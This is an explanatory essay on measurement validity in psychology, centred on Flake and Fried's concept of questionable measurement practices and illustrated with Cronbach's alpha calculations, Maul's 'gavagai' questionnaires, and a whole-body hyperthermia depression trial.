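# Questionable measurement practices: Flake and Fried's "Measurement Schmeasurement"

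## What makes a psychological measure valid

In *Measurement Schmeasurement* (2020), the psychologists Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried argue that researchers in psychology often choose, alter and score their measures without reporting or defending those decisions, which leaves readers unable to judge whether a study's conclusions hold. They call such decisions questionable measurement practices. Their argument depends on the older idea of a measure's validity, which psychologists still disagree about.

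Nobody can observe a person's depression directly, only its supposed signs, such as low mood, bad sleep and tiredness. Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a postulated attribute of people that we assume their test performance reflects. A measure is any procedure that produces a number to represent the construct. For depression, it is usually a questionnaire, or scale. People read a list of statements, called items ("I felt sad", "I slept badly"), and mark how often each one applied to them in the past two weeks, and the researcher adds up the scores. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the total as a measurement of depression rather than of something else, such as poor physical health or a readiness to complain.

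### Reliability, factors and invariance

Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, occasions or raters. If a woman scores 5 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday while her condition stays the same, the scale is of little use for measuring anything about her. The index of reliability that researchers report most often is Cronbach's alpha, which they compute from how strongly the items vary together. For a scale of k items:

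alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how widely people's answers spread. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total scores is much larger than the sum of the item variances. The fraction in the formula then shrinks and alpha moves towards 1. Suppose a depression scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of items correlates at 0.5. The item variances sum to 4. The variance of the total is 4 plus 0.5 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of items, which makes 10. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.80, which most journals would accept without comment.

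A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing. A scale could have twelve items, six about mood and six about sleep, again with variances of 1. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.7 and mood items are uncorrelated with sleep items, the variance of the total is 12 + 60 × 0.7 = 54, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/54), about 0.85. That is higher than in the first example, even though the total combines two unrelated attributes.

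To detect this, researchers examine the scale's factor structure, which is the number of underlying dimensions (factors) a statistical model needs to reproduce the correlations among the items, and which items go with which factor. Factor analysis of the twelve items would produce two factors. But even when a scale has a single clear factor, that factor may not be what the scale is meant to measure. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of using hair length to measure intelligence. Anyone can measure hair length reliably, and studies would repeatedly find that women are more intelligent than men, even though hair length doesn't measure intelligence.

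A researcher can even raise alpha by making a scale worse. If ten rewordings of "I felt sad" replace a depression scale's items on sleep, appetite and concentration, alpha will rise because the rewordings correlate almost perfectly, but the score will no longer cover most of depression. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that strong correlations among items support a test's validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them.

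Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the measure relates to the construct in the same way in each group. Two people who are equally depressed should be equally likely to give each answer, whatever their sex, language or state of health. An item about tiredness probably violates this among patients on chemotherapy, who will endorse it whether or not they are depressed. Treatment can also break invariance. If therapy teaches patients to notice and name their feelings, their answers may change even though their depression does not, and comparing scores before and after treatment will then give a wrong estimate of the therapy's effect.

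### Validity as a network of predictions

A test can be validated by comparing it with a criterion, if there is an outcome that everyone accepts as the real thing. An employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks picks out good workers by waiting to see who works well. For depression, the natural candidate is a psychiatrist's diagnosis, but the psychiatrist is also inferring something unseen from a sample of behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. No one knows whether that is a better sign of rigidity than a test score. If each criterion must be validated against another, the process never ends.

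Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by a whole set of predicted relations. A theory contains laws that relate the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they called this system of laws a nomological network. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Scores have next to no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result is conclusive, but together they substantially support the anxiety interpretation.

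To validate a depression scale, a researcher would have to state predictions about its scores in advance and then test them. The researcher might predict, for example, that scores will rise after bereavement, fall under effective treatment, be higher among psychiatric patients than among their neighbours, and bear little relation to vocabulary.

Psychology, however, has few laws from which to build such a network. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports a fair consensus that nobody has ever identified a nomological network of the original kind in education or the social sciences. Researchers usually offer a loose collection of correlations instead. Cronbach and Meehl partly expected this, conceding that psychology worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that a sketchy network leaves the meaning of its constructs vague. A failed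 prediction is also hard to interpret, since the fault may lie in the test, the other measure or the theory.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made part of the programme concrete in 1959. They asked for two kinds of evidence. Measures of the same construct by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different constructs should agree less (discriminant evidence). The different methods matter because two questionnaires filled in by the same person may correlate for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct, such as that person's wish to look good. Schimmack illustrates the point with ratings of children's attention problems, in which mothers, fathers and teachers each judged whether a child listens and whether the child is organised. Averaging the correlations he prints gives this:

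| Pair of ratings compared | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, different raters | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Different questions, different raters | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Different questions, same rater | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

The raters agree to some extent, so there is convergent evidence. There is almost no discriminant evidence, because two raters' answers correlate nearly as strongly when the questions differ as when they are the same. Mothers' ratings of organisation even correlate slightly more with fathers' ratings of listening (0.49) than with fathers' ratings of organisation (0.44). The ratings depend more on who answers than on which question is asked. In a statistical model of the same data, the correlation between the two supposed symptoms was 0.99.

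For a depression scale, Campbell and Fiske would want self-reports, clinicians' interviews and perhaps relatives' ratings to agree with each other more closely than with measures of anxiety. This is expensive, and Schimmack says at least three independent methods are needed, because when there are only two and they disagree, nobody can tell which is at fault. Depression is especially difficult because relatives cannot feel the patient's mood, so when their ratings disagree with a self-report, the error may be in their ratings rather than in the scale.

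### Valid scores or valid tests

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, brought all these kinds of evidence together under a single concept of validity. He treated validity as a property of how people interpret scores and act on those interpretations, rather than of the test itself. He named two main threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow, like the scale with ten questions about sadness. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the score, like the tiredness of the chemotherapy patients. He also counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence, and distinguished harm caused by a flaw in the test from harm caused by a bad policy applied to an accurate score.

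On this view, a depression scale can be called valid only for a particular use. Using it to screen patients in a clinic requires a different argument from using it to track change in a drug trial or to compare two countries. This seems right as a description of what can go wrong, but it is less useful as a guide to work because, as the critics Hathcoat reviews complain, it gives test developers no indication of where the evidence should begin and end.

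Another objection is philosophical. Borsboom, Cramer, Kievit and colleagues (2009) point out in *The End of Construct Validity* that if validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, were valid until chemists refuted the theory and invalid afterwards. Most people would prefer to say that these measurements never measured anything.

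Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) had already proposed an alternative in *The concept of validity*. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because the mercury expands as it gets hotter. The definition does not include correlations with other attributes, and researchers instead have to explain how the attribute produces the score. For a depression scale, they would have to show that depression exists over and above its symptoms, and trace how more of it leads a person to choose higher-scoring answers.

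This standard states plainly what most people mean when they ask whether a test works. The main objection is that nobody can meet it for constructs like depression, and Borsboom came to accept that objection. In *Psychological Constructs as Organizing Principles* (2023), he writes that he tried for years to produce believable causal accounts for general intelligence, neuroticism, attitudes and psychiatric conditions, and failed. He now favours a view in which symptoms affect one another, as when bad sleep makes people tired. "Depression" is then the name of the whole network, and asking whether a questionnaire measures it means asking whether its items cover the right symptoms. Reliability also has to be interpreted differently, since a low alpha may show only that the symptoms are loosely connected rather than badly measured.

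### Maul's nonsense questionnaires

In 2017 the measurement researcher Andrew Maul ran the standard checks on questionnaires he had designed to measure nothing. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, summarise his three studies and repeat parts of them. Maul began with an eight-item scale of beliefs about whether people can change their intelligence, and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for a thought experiment about translation. About 400 people said how far they agreed with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Alpha was 0.91, and two correlated factors accounted for 99% of the variance that the items shared. Scores correlated 0.41 with the original intelligence scale and 0.09 with each of two personality traits, agreeableness and openness.

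The rest of each sentence may have given people some meaning to respond to, so in the second study Maul used *lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, and in the third he removed the statements and left only the item numbers. Alpha was 0.96 both times, and a single factor explained more than 90% of the shared variance. Maul concluded that researchers should expect good-looking results like these from survey data by default, and should not treat them as evidence of validity.

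Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, accepted most of Maul's recommendations but not this inference. They replied that near-identical items will always look reliable, however people understand them. Respondents may have substituted their own meaning for "gavagai" and answered consistently, in which case the scale did measure something, if only a jumble of private interpretations. They added that, in their experience, good results are not the default, since researchers usually have to cut and reword items to get them. They would have found it far more damning if items picked at random from different questionnaires had done as well. Another reply, *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit*, also disputes the demonstration while strongly agreeing with Maul's overall message.

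Arias and colleagues tested the private-meaning explanation by asking 610 people what they had taken "gavagai" to mean. About 81% had given it a meaning. Among those who read it as "intelligence", alpha was 0.97 and scores correlated 0.94 with the real intelligence scale, as expected, since the two scales meant the same thing to them. Among the 19% who gave it no meaning, alpha fell to 0.55. Across the whole sample, alpha was 0.92 even though a one-factor model fitted badly (0.61 on an index where researchers usually want 0.95 or more). These results weaken the evidence from Maul's first study.

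His second study holds up better. Arias and colleagues gave 548 people seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", and asked how well each described them. Alpha was 0.89 and a one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, better than it fitted a set of real adjectives for extraversion. The researchers had to compare it with a different kind of model to find that respondents fell into three groups rather than along a continuum. Some kept to the middle of the response scale, some disagreed with everything and some answered more or less at random. But seven statements that an earlier researcher had chosen because they were unrelated showed no common factor, much as Rhemtulla and colleagues had expected. So a scale fails these checks when its items differ in content and people respond to the content, but it may well pass when people ignore it.

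None of the theories of validity has to count the gavagai scale as valid. Cronbach and Meehl would ask for the theory that predicted its correlations, and Maul had none. Campbell and Fiske would discount the correlation of 0.41, because it is between two questionnaires with almost the same wording and the same respondents. On the causal definition, the scale can't be a valid measure of gavagai, because no such attribute exists. But Maul's results do count against the practice of treating alpha and a well-fitting factor model as enough evidence of validity. Maul got an alpha of 0.96 from a list of numbers with no questions beside them, so an alpha of 0.91 reported alone for a depression scale is weaker evidence than it seems.

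## What Flake and Fried call questionable, and the six questions they ask

In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, Flake and Fried (2020) define a questionable measurement practice (QMP) as a decision by researchers that raises doubts about the validity of a study's measures, and so of its conclusions. Reporting only alpha is one of many examples. They use "measurement" to mean everything researchers do to arrive at a number, from theorising about the construct to calculating the final score. This covers laboratory tasks and brain scans as well as questionnaires, but not qualitative research that produces no numbers.

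Suppose a researcher drops one item from a ten-item depression scale and doesn't mention it in her article. She may have forgotten to mention it, not known that it mattered, not cared, or dropped the item because the treatment looked useless with it included. Readers see the same article in every case. Flake and Fried count all of these as questionable measurement practices (QMPs), whatever the motive. They focus on transparency because readers who know about the dropped item and the reason for it can judge the decision without guessing at her motives.

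Psychologists already had the term "questionable research practice", or QRP, for practices that exploit unclear rules to get a desired result, such as excluding participants without giving a reason. That definition includes a purpose, but people also use the term for honest mistakes, and some psychologists have proposed "questionable reporting practices" instead. Flake and Fried define QMPs without mentioning a purpose. They also call QMPs broader than QRPs, arguing that discussions of QRPs are mostly about distorted statistics. More accurately, the two overlap, since excluding inconvenient participants need not involve a measure.

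P-hacking, which means trying out analyses until one is statistically significant, is the best-known QRP. A researcher who scores a scale in several ways and publishes only the one that gave a significant result has p-hacked and also committed a QMP. Another researcher might use a scale that nobody has checked, but publish her plan in advance, recruit thousands of people and score the scale only once. She has not p-hacked, but there is still reason to doubt her conclusion. Fraud is the extreme case, where a researcher lies about what participants answered or how she scored it, but a QMP doesn't require lying.

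### Four kinds of validity

Flake and Fried argue that hidden measurement choices threaten other types of validity as well as construct validity. They use the classification of validity types that William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell (the Campbell who worked with Fiske) published in 2002.

Internal validity is how well a study's design supports a claim about cause and effect. In a psychotherapy trial, treated patients might fill in a depression scale in front of their therapist while control patients fill it in at home. People may report fewer symptoms with the therapist watching, and the therapy would look effective even if it did nothing. Readers can spot this only if the researchers report how they gave the scale.

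External validity is how far a finding extends to other people and settings. If researchers shorten a scale by keeping the items that worked best among students but don't report this, a doctor can't know that the shortened scale may work differently among 70-year-old patients.

Statistical-conclusion validity is whether researchers draw the right conclusion from a statistical test. They normally accept a 5% risk of a significant result when there is no real effect. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it on four unrelated scales, the chance that at least one result is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Depression scales correlate with one another, so the chance would be lower, though still above 5%. A reader who hears about only one of the scales will assume the risk was 5%.

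Researchers weaken construct validity when they name a scale without reporting its items. For example, three of the four items in a "depression scale" might be about sleep.

### The six questions, put to a trial of heat treatment

Flake and Fried want researchers to avoid QMPs by answering six questions in their reports, and they suggest that reviewers and readers ask the same questions. They don't prescribe a particular measure or theory of validity. The questions are easier to assess when applied to a real study. Flake and Fried had already criticised a suitable one in 2018, in *Measurement Matters*, an article for the Association for Psychological Science.

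Clemens Janssen and colleagues gave depressed patients a single session in a heated chamber, which raised their core body temperature to 38.5°C. A control group had a sham session with much less heat. The researchers randomly assigned 34 patients, 30 of whom stayed in the trial, and reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2016 that heat relieved depression for up to six weeks. According to Fried and Flake, the researchers had used four scales, and the heated group did significantly better than the sham group on only one. The three null results appeared only in the supplementary materials.

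The first question is "What is your construct?" because every later choice depends on the answer. Researchers should define the construct and describe the theory and research behind it. Flake and Fried cite a formal theory of panic disorder whose creators defined each variable and process, so others can use it to work out what to measure. Definitions of giftedness and charisma are often poor. In the heating trial, the construct was the severity of depression. The researchers named it but did not define it in the trial's public registration, *Whole Body Hyperthermia and Major Depression (MDD)*, as reproduced by trials.co. Patients had to meet the standard psychiatric criteria for major depression. Those criteria determine who counts as depressed, but not what makes one patient more depressed than another, and scales differ a great deal on this. Fried and Flake report that commonly used depression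 scales cover more than 50 symptoms in total, and that a third of the symptoms in the most cited scale appear in none of the other common ones.

Researchers must then explain why and how they selected their measure, ideally before analysing any data, and report the existing evidence that it is valid for people like their participants. Flake and Fried cite counts of at least 280 scales for depression and 65 for emotions, 19 of them for anger. With so many scales, their names can easily mislead researchers. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures assess the same thing because they share a name. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale" in a single database. The jangle fallacy is assuming that measures with different names assess different things.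 Scores for grit (perseverance and passion for long-term goals) correlate 0.84 with scores for conscientiousness, so the two may be the same trait. Such confusions affect results. In one meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −0.44 to −0.19 depending on the scales used.

In their registration, Janssen and colleagues named the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, which a clinician completes after interviewing the patient, as the primary outcome, the main measure by which they would judge the treatment. They listed another depression scale, the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptoms, as a secondary outcome. They gave no reason for preferring the Hamilton scale, but an obvious one is that it allows comparison with drug trials. In *Hyperthermia as an Antidepressant?*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic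 (2016) was able to compare the result with the three or four Hamilton points by which antidepressants typically beat a placebo. The version of the registration reproduced on trials.co dates from August 2015, three months after the trial ended. To confirm that the researchers chose the Hamilton scale in advance, a reader would have to compare this version with the one they first posted in June 2012.

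The third question is about what exactly the researchers used. They should report the measure's source, the number and wording of the items, the response options, the version and language, and how participants received it. The name alone isn't enough, since the Hamilton scale, for example, has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items. The trial does well on this point. A later paper from it, *Association of plasma cytokines and antidepressant response following mild-intensity whole-body hyperthermia* (Flux, Smith and colleagues, 2023), states that trained raters used the 17-item version before treatment and one, two, four and six weeks after it, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. One detail, the Hamilton score required to enter the trial, is still unclear. The paper gives at least 16 at baseline, but the registration gives at least 18 at screening and at least 14 on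 the day of treatment.

Next, researchers have to say how they turned answers into scores. They may reverse the scoring of negatively worded items, merge response categories, leave items out, average the rest, or divide people into groups such as "depressed" and "not depressed". Flake and Fried want each step reported and justified, preferably with the rules fixed beforehand and the computer code made public. Knobel, Hanusch and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-Body Hyperthermia (WBH) in Psychiatry*, give the trial's average Hamilton scores, from which the gaps below follow:

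| Time | Heated group | Sham group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 20.71 | 22.75 | 2.04 |
| Week 1 | 14.80 | 20.86 | 6.06 |
| Week 2 | 12.67 | 18.71 | 6.04 |
| Week 4 | 12.93 | 17.79 | 4.86 |
| Week 6 | 12.40 | 17.21 | 4.81 |

A week after treatment, the heated group was 6 points better off. But it had started 2 points lower, so if researchers compare changes since baseline, the advantage is 4 points. Flux and colleagues give different baselines for 29 of the patients (21.8 and 22.6), which make the advantage about 5.3 points. Readers need to know which comparison a researcher has made.

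The trial's published effect size caused a similar confusion, though the problem lay more in the analysis than in the scoring. Janssen and colleagues reported a Cohen's d of 2.23 at week 1. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A value of 0.8 counts as large. Neuroskeptic calculated 1.35 from the averages and standard deviations in the same article. Charles Raison, the trial's senior author, replied that the higher figure came from a statistical model and that the team would replace it with one calculated from the raw data.

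The fifth question is "Did you modify the scale? And if so, how and why?" Before collecting data, researchers can reword, add or drop items, or change the response options. Afterwards, they can drop or regroup items. Flake and Fried accept that there are sometimes good reasons for such changes, but want to know what changed, when and why. In an earlier review, Flake and two colleagues found researchers who had merged two separate scales into one on the basis of alpha. In the heating trial, the 17-item score was "derived from the 31-item instrument", according to the registration. This suggests that raters asked about more symptoms than the researchers counted. The researchers declared this openly and the 17-item version is a recognised one, so there is little to object to, although the same interviews could have produced other totals.

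Finally, Flake and Fried ask whether the researchers created a measure on the fly. Those who did should explain why no existing measure would do, answer the other five questions for the new one, and report any evidence of its validity or admit that they have none. Most of the questionnaires in Many Labs 2, a large project to repeat published experiments, appear to have been created this way. Janssen and colleagues did not have this problem with their main measure, the Hamilton scale, which was long established.

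### The results in the supplement

The trial does fairly well on the six questions because none of them deals directly with what Fried and Flake objected to, which is a weakness in the questions. Researchers could describe the Hamilton scale perfectly and still leave three other results out of the article. The closest requirement, under the fourth question, is that researchers describe all the analyses they conducted, but the paper explains this in terms of how they arrived at a score. Fried and Flake address the problem better in their 2018 article, where they recommend using several measures to show whether a finding depends on the scale, and registering the study in advance to prevent selective reporting.

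In a 2016 reply to Neuroskeptic, Raison wrote that the first version of the paper included statistics on the secondary measures, and that the team were "asked to remove these on revision". He also described the results more favourably than Fried and Flake later did. He said patients' self-reported symptoms had improved a week after treatment, and their functioning and quality of life had improved for a couple of weeks, though this had disappeared by week 6. Both accounts could be true if there were benefits at single time points but not over the whole six weeks. If Raison is right about the revision, the omission is a good example of a QMP without bad intent by the researchers.

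His reply also suggests that some of the secondary measures were not depression scales. A treatment could relieve depression without improving quality of life within six weeks, so a null result on a quality-of-life measure would be weaker evidence against it. With only 30 patients, the trial could also easily miss a moderate benefit on a given scale. And if the researchers did choose the Hamilton scale in advance, the 19% risk of a false positive doesn't apply to its result. The null results therefore make it less certain that heat relieves depression as patients experience it, rather than as clinicians rate it, but they don't refute the trial's main finding. Anyone who read only the article could not have known about this added uncertainty.

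Later writers mostly reported only the Hamilton result. Moore (2016), in *Whole-Body Hyperthermia for Depression*, a review for practising psychiatrists, gave only the Hamilton scores and suggested that the results might encourage readers to recommend saunas alongside other treatment. Hanusch and Janssen (2019), in *The impact of whole-body hyperthermia interventions on mood and depression*, also summarised the trial by its Hamilton scores, although Janssen was the trial's lead author.

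### Objections

One objection to the definition of a QMP is that readers will disagree about whether a decision "raises doubts". Someone who accepts Borsboom's causal definition of validity will doubt almost every use of a depression scale, while a busy clinician may doubt none. Flake and Fried expect such disagreement. They write that three reviewers may have three ideas about the most rigorous way to measure depression, but that none can assess a study's choice without knowing what it was. This is a good defence of the six questions but a weaker defence of the definition. Anyone who wants to count QMPs has to count something more definite, such as missing sources or unexplained changes to a scale, and then argue separately that these are reasons for doubt.

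A commenter under the 2018 article objected more radically that psychological attributes are not quantities, so psychologists who add up answers are not measuring anything. On that view, complete openness about scoring would not fix the main mistake. Flake and Fried avoid the dispute by counting any procedure that produces a number for a variable as measurement. That is reasonable for a paper about reporting, but answering their questions therefore can't establish that depression is a quantity.

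Flake and Fried themselves concede that thorough answers to all six questions do not make a study's inferences valid. Maul could have reported every detail of his gavagai questionnaire without making it valid. They argue that transparency is still a necessary first step, because nobody can debate how bad a measure is when the information is missing. This seems right in Maul's case, where the first question alone would expose the scale because he had no construct to define. That question would be less effective against a researcher with a plausible definition and a bad questionnaire.

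Disclosure alone doesn't make studies comparable. In *A Randomized Trial Testing a Novel Mind and Body Intervention for Depression*, Mason, Hartogensis and colleagues (2025) gave 30 depressed people psychotherapy with either heat or a sham treatment. They fully describe their measure, the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. It has 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3 and added up. Scores fell by 19.1 points with heat and 21.1 with the sham. This was a pilot trial, too small to test whether heat works, and the sham may itself have had some effect. But even with thousands of patients, we would need further evidence linking the Beck and Hamilton scales to compare a gap of 2 points on the first with a gap of 6 on the second.

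Elson and colleagues think this problem is general. They repeat an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because none wants to use anyone else's. Most of the measures in the American Psychological Association's records appear in only one or two studies, and researchers show no sign of settling on common ones. Even if every researcher discloses every decision, readers need a special review of methods to discover that a literature has used different items and scoring rules under one name. Evidence that one version is valid is then little evidence that the others are. For example, researchers often drop "poorly performing" items to raise a scale's reliability, but this procedure leads them to drop different items in different samples.

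They therefore want journals to enforce standards. Under their SOBER guidelines (Standardisation Of BEhavior Research), editors would reject studies that use new measures without validity evidence from independent data. Researchers who modified a scale would have to show in a separate sample that the change served a purpose or made no difference. They would also register their scoring rules in advance as computer code, and report means and standard deviations so that others could combine results. Flake and Fried, by contrast, would let researchers use an untested measure if they justified it and listed the lack of evidence as a limitation.

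Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *The proliferation of measures in psychology*, oppose the drive to restrict new measures. They accept that proliferation is sometimes a sign of questionable practices, but argue that it is also a normal part of science and helps theories develop, and that restricting it might hold psychology back. The history of validity gives them some support, because a field with one official depression scale could not carry out Campbell and Fiske's comparison of different methods. A standard scale also isn't necessarily a good one. The Hamilton scale is among the few measures with more than 10,000 recorded uses, but wide use doesn't show that it measures depression better than its rivals. Researchers could meet much of what both sides want by including one common scale in every trial, along with any others they think better, and publishing all the results.

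## How common hidden measurement choices are and what harm they do

Flake and Fried's warning depends on four claims: that researchers often leave out information about their measures, that the checks they leave out would often have failed, that the choices they don't mention can change a study's result and some researchers take advantage of this, and that all of this makes findings harder to replicate when someone repeats the study. There is strong evidence for the first claim but very little for the last.

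### What articles leave out

Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, drew a random sample of articles published in 2014 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal. In 35 articles they found 433 different scales. The articles cited a source for 53% of the scales, stated that the researchers had made another 7% themselves, and gave no source for the remaining 40%. Researchers had altered about a fifth of the scales with a cited source, often without new evidence that the altered version worked. Readers couldn't tell how many items 79 of the scales had.

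Flake and colleagues read only the Method sections, so they may have missed evidence elsewhere in an article. A missing citation also doesn't prove that a researcher invented the scale. But the problem extends beyond one journal. Flake and Fried cite a review of emotion research in which 69% of 356 uses of measures came with no reference to earlier work or to any systematic development.

People who repeat someone else's study need to know exactly what the first team measured. *Construct validity and the validity of replication studies* (Flake, Davidson and colleagues, 2022) examined the measures in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which researchers repeated 100 published studies. The replication teams used 40 translated scales, and Flake notes in a talk on this work, *Measurement and the Next Generation of Open Science Reform*, that only 8 of these translations already existed.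 In one case the original wording was unclear, and the replicators used the wrong items.

In Many Labs 2, laboratories around the world repeated the same set of studies. According to Flake and Fried, 34 of the project's 43 scales appeared to be ad hoc. *Measurement practices in large-scale replications* (Shaw, Cloos and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the project's measures and found that they were often short and that the original articles reported little evidence of their validity.

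The most detailed and most recent review is *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting in original and replication psychological research* by Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026). They turned Flake and Fried's six questions into 23 criteria, such as whether the number of items is clear, and applied them to 77 measures in 56 Many Labs replications and in the original articles. The table compares their results with those of the earlier reviews.

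| Review | Studies | Reported reliability | Reported validity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flake and colleagues (2017) | Original | 79% | 13% (factor analysis only) |
| Flake, Davidson and colleagues (2022) | Original | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| | Replication | 37.1% | 6.2% |
| Goos and colleagues (2026) | Original | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| | Replication | 11.4% | 14.3% |

The percentages from the first and last reviews cover only scales with two or more items, because alpha and factor analysis don't apply to a single question. Nearly half of the measures Goos and colleagues coded were single questions, and none of the original articles gave validity evidence for them.

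Goos and colleagues found all the information needed to reuse a measure for 45.5% of measures in the replications, but only 5.2% (4 of 77) in the original studies. The second figure is low partly because a measure failed if even one detail was missing. If researchers had an independent 70% chance of reporting each of eight details, they would report all eight for only about 6% of measures. The rates for individual details give a fairer picture. The original articles made the number of items clear for 88% of measures, but explained how the researchers combined answers into a score for only 52%, and identified the exact version of the measure for only 30%.

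Some of the replicators' omissions are also easy to excuse, because Goos and colleagues coded protocols written before data collection, which could not contain an alpha from the new sample. But when they looked for these figures in the projects' reports and supplementary files, they didn't find them there either. Their criteria were not unusually strict, since they had relaxed 14 of the 23 after early results suggested that the original versions were too demanding.

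None of these reviews covers original articles written after Flake and Fried's paper, so we can't tell from them whether authors now report more. The claim that older articles leave out information is about as well supported as such a claim can be.

### What the missing tests would have shown

Researchers might leave checks out of an article because they ran them and found no problems. Hussey and Hughes (2020) tested this in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, using data from 144,496 experimental sessions on 26 scales from 15 popular questionnaires. Judged on internal consistency alone, which is what most articles report, 88% of the scales looked good. Hussey and Hughes then added tests of whether people's scores were stable over time, whether the items had the expected factor structure, and whether the scale was invariant across age groups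 and between men and women. Only one of the 26 scales (4%) did well on every test.

They also found that scales failed most often on the tests that researchers report least often. They suggested that researchers may be "v-hacking", or choosing which validity tests to run and report so that a measure looks good.

Schimmack attacked these results in a series of furious blog posts, mainly over the factor model. Hussey and Hughes assumed that each item reflects only one trait, but people also differ in how readily they agree with any statement and how flatteringly they describe themselves. Schimmack refitted the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on five broad personality traits, using answers from 340,000 Canadians. On the fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.95, the model scored 0.734 without factors for these two habits, and 0.953 with them and some further adjustments.

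The cut-offs also mattered. Hussey and Hughes called a scale's fit good only if it passed four cut-offs, and the inventory's agreeableness scale passed three and missed the fourth by 0.003. Judgments of invariance also depend on cut-offs. When Schimmack required items to relate to the traits equally strongly in men and women, the fit index fell from about 0.95 to 0.925. Some researchers would call that a failure, although the estimates for the two sexes were almost identical.

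This is a good objection to the figure of 4%, but it supports the scales less than Schimmack suggests. He reanalysed only one questionnaire, with five scales. Even if all five deserved a pass on every test, at most 6 of the 26 scales would have done well, or 23%. Sum scores also need care. In his own model, people's tendency to flatter themselves accounts for between 13% and 19% of the variance in each of the five scores, and he accepts that this can produce false correlations with other questionnaires. He reached his final model by adding links between items and traits that the simple version lacked. These may all be sensible, but another analyst could have added different ones.

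Eunike Wetzel and Brent Roberts published a more restrained reply, *Commentary on Hussey and Hughes (2020)*, in the same journal in December 2020. According to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, they argued that psychologists had not ignored these issues, that the models didn't match many of the constructs, and that it was a mistake to treat invariance as something a scale either has or lacks. The last point seems right to me in substance for most uses of a scale, because a tiny difference between men and women on one item needn't invalidate a comparison.

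Better evidence comes from Shaw and colleagues, who examined how measures performed in new data. In the Many Labs 2 replications, measures had better statistical properties when their original articles gave more validity evidence. Translated scales were less reliable than the originals.

Goos and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed answers to 19 scales, each used in about 35 laboratories. Alpha averaged 0.66, below the 0.70 that many researchers treat as a minimum. For 14 of the scales, it varied between laboratories more than chance would explain. A single factor was enough in 63% of the analyses, and there were two in 22%. The original authors had tended to report alpha for the scales that later turned out to be reliable. Goos and colleagues warn that 19 scales are too few to be sure of this, and that small samples in each laboratory make scales look worse than they are.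 Still, a reader has some reason to expect a worse measure when an article gives no reliability or validity evidence.

### How much scoring choices can change a result

Flake and Fried point out that a researcher can compute a sum score from a ten-item questionnaire in 1,023 ways. Each item is either included or left out, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, minus the one with no items. Subscales and other scoring methods add more.

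The 19% risk of a false positive with four unrelated depression scales is one case of a general formula, 1 − 0.95^k for k unrelated scores:

| Unrelated scores tried | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The count of 1,023 possible scores greatly exaggerates the number of separate chances to find a false positive, because scores from one questionnaire overlap heavily. For example, if ten items have equal variances and every pair correlates at 0.5, the total without item 1 correlates at 0.99 with the total without item 2. If chance has made one of these totals significant, it has probably done the same to the other, so trying both adds almost nothing to the risk. The overall risk is therefore lower than it would be with 1,023 unrelated scores, which would make a false positive practically certain.

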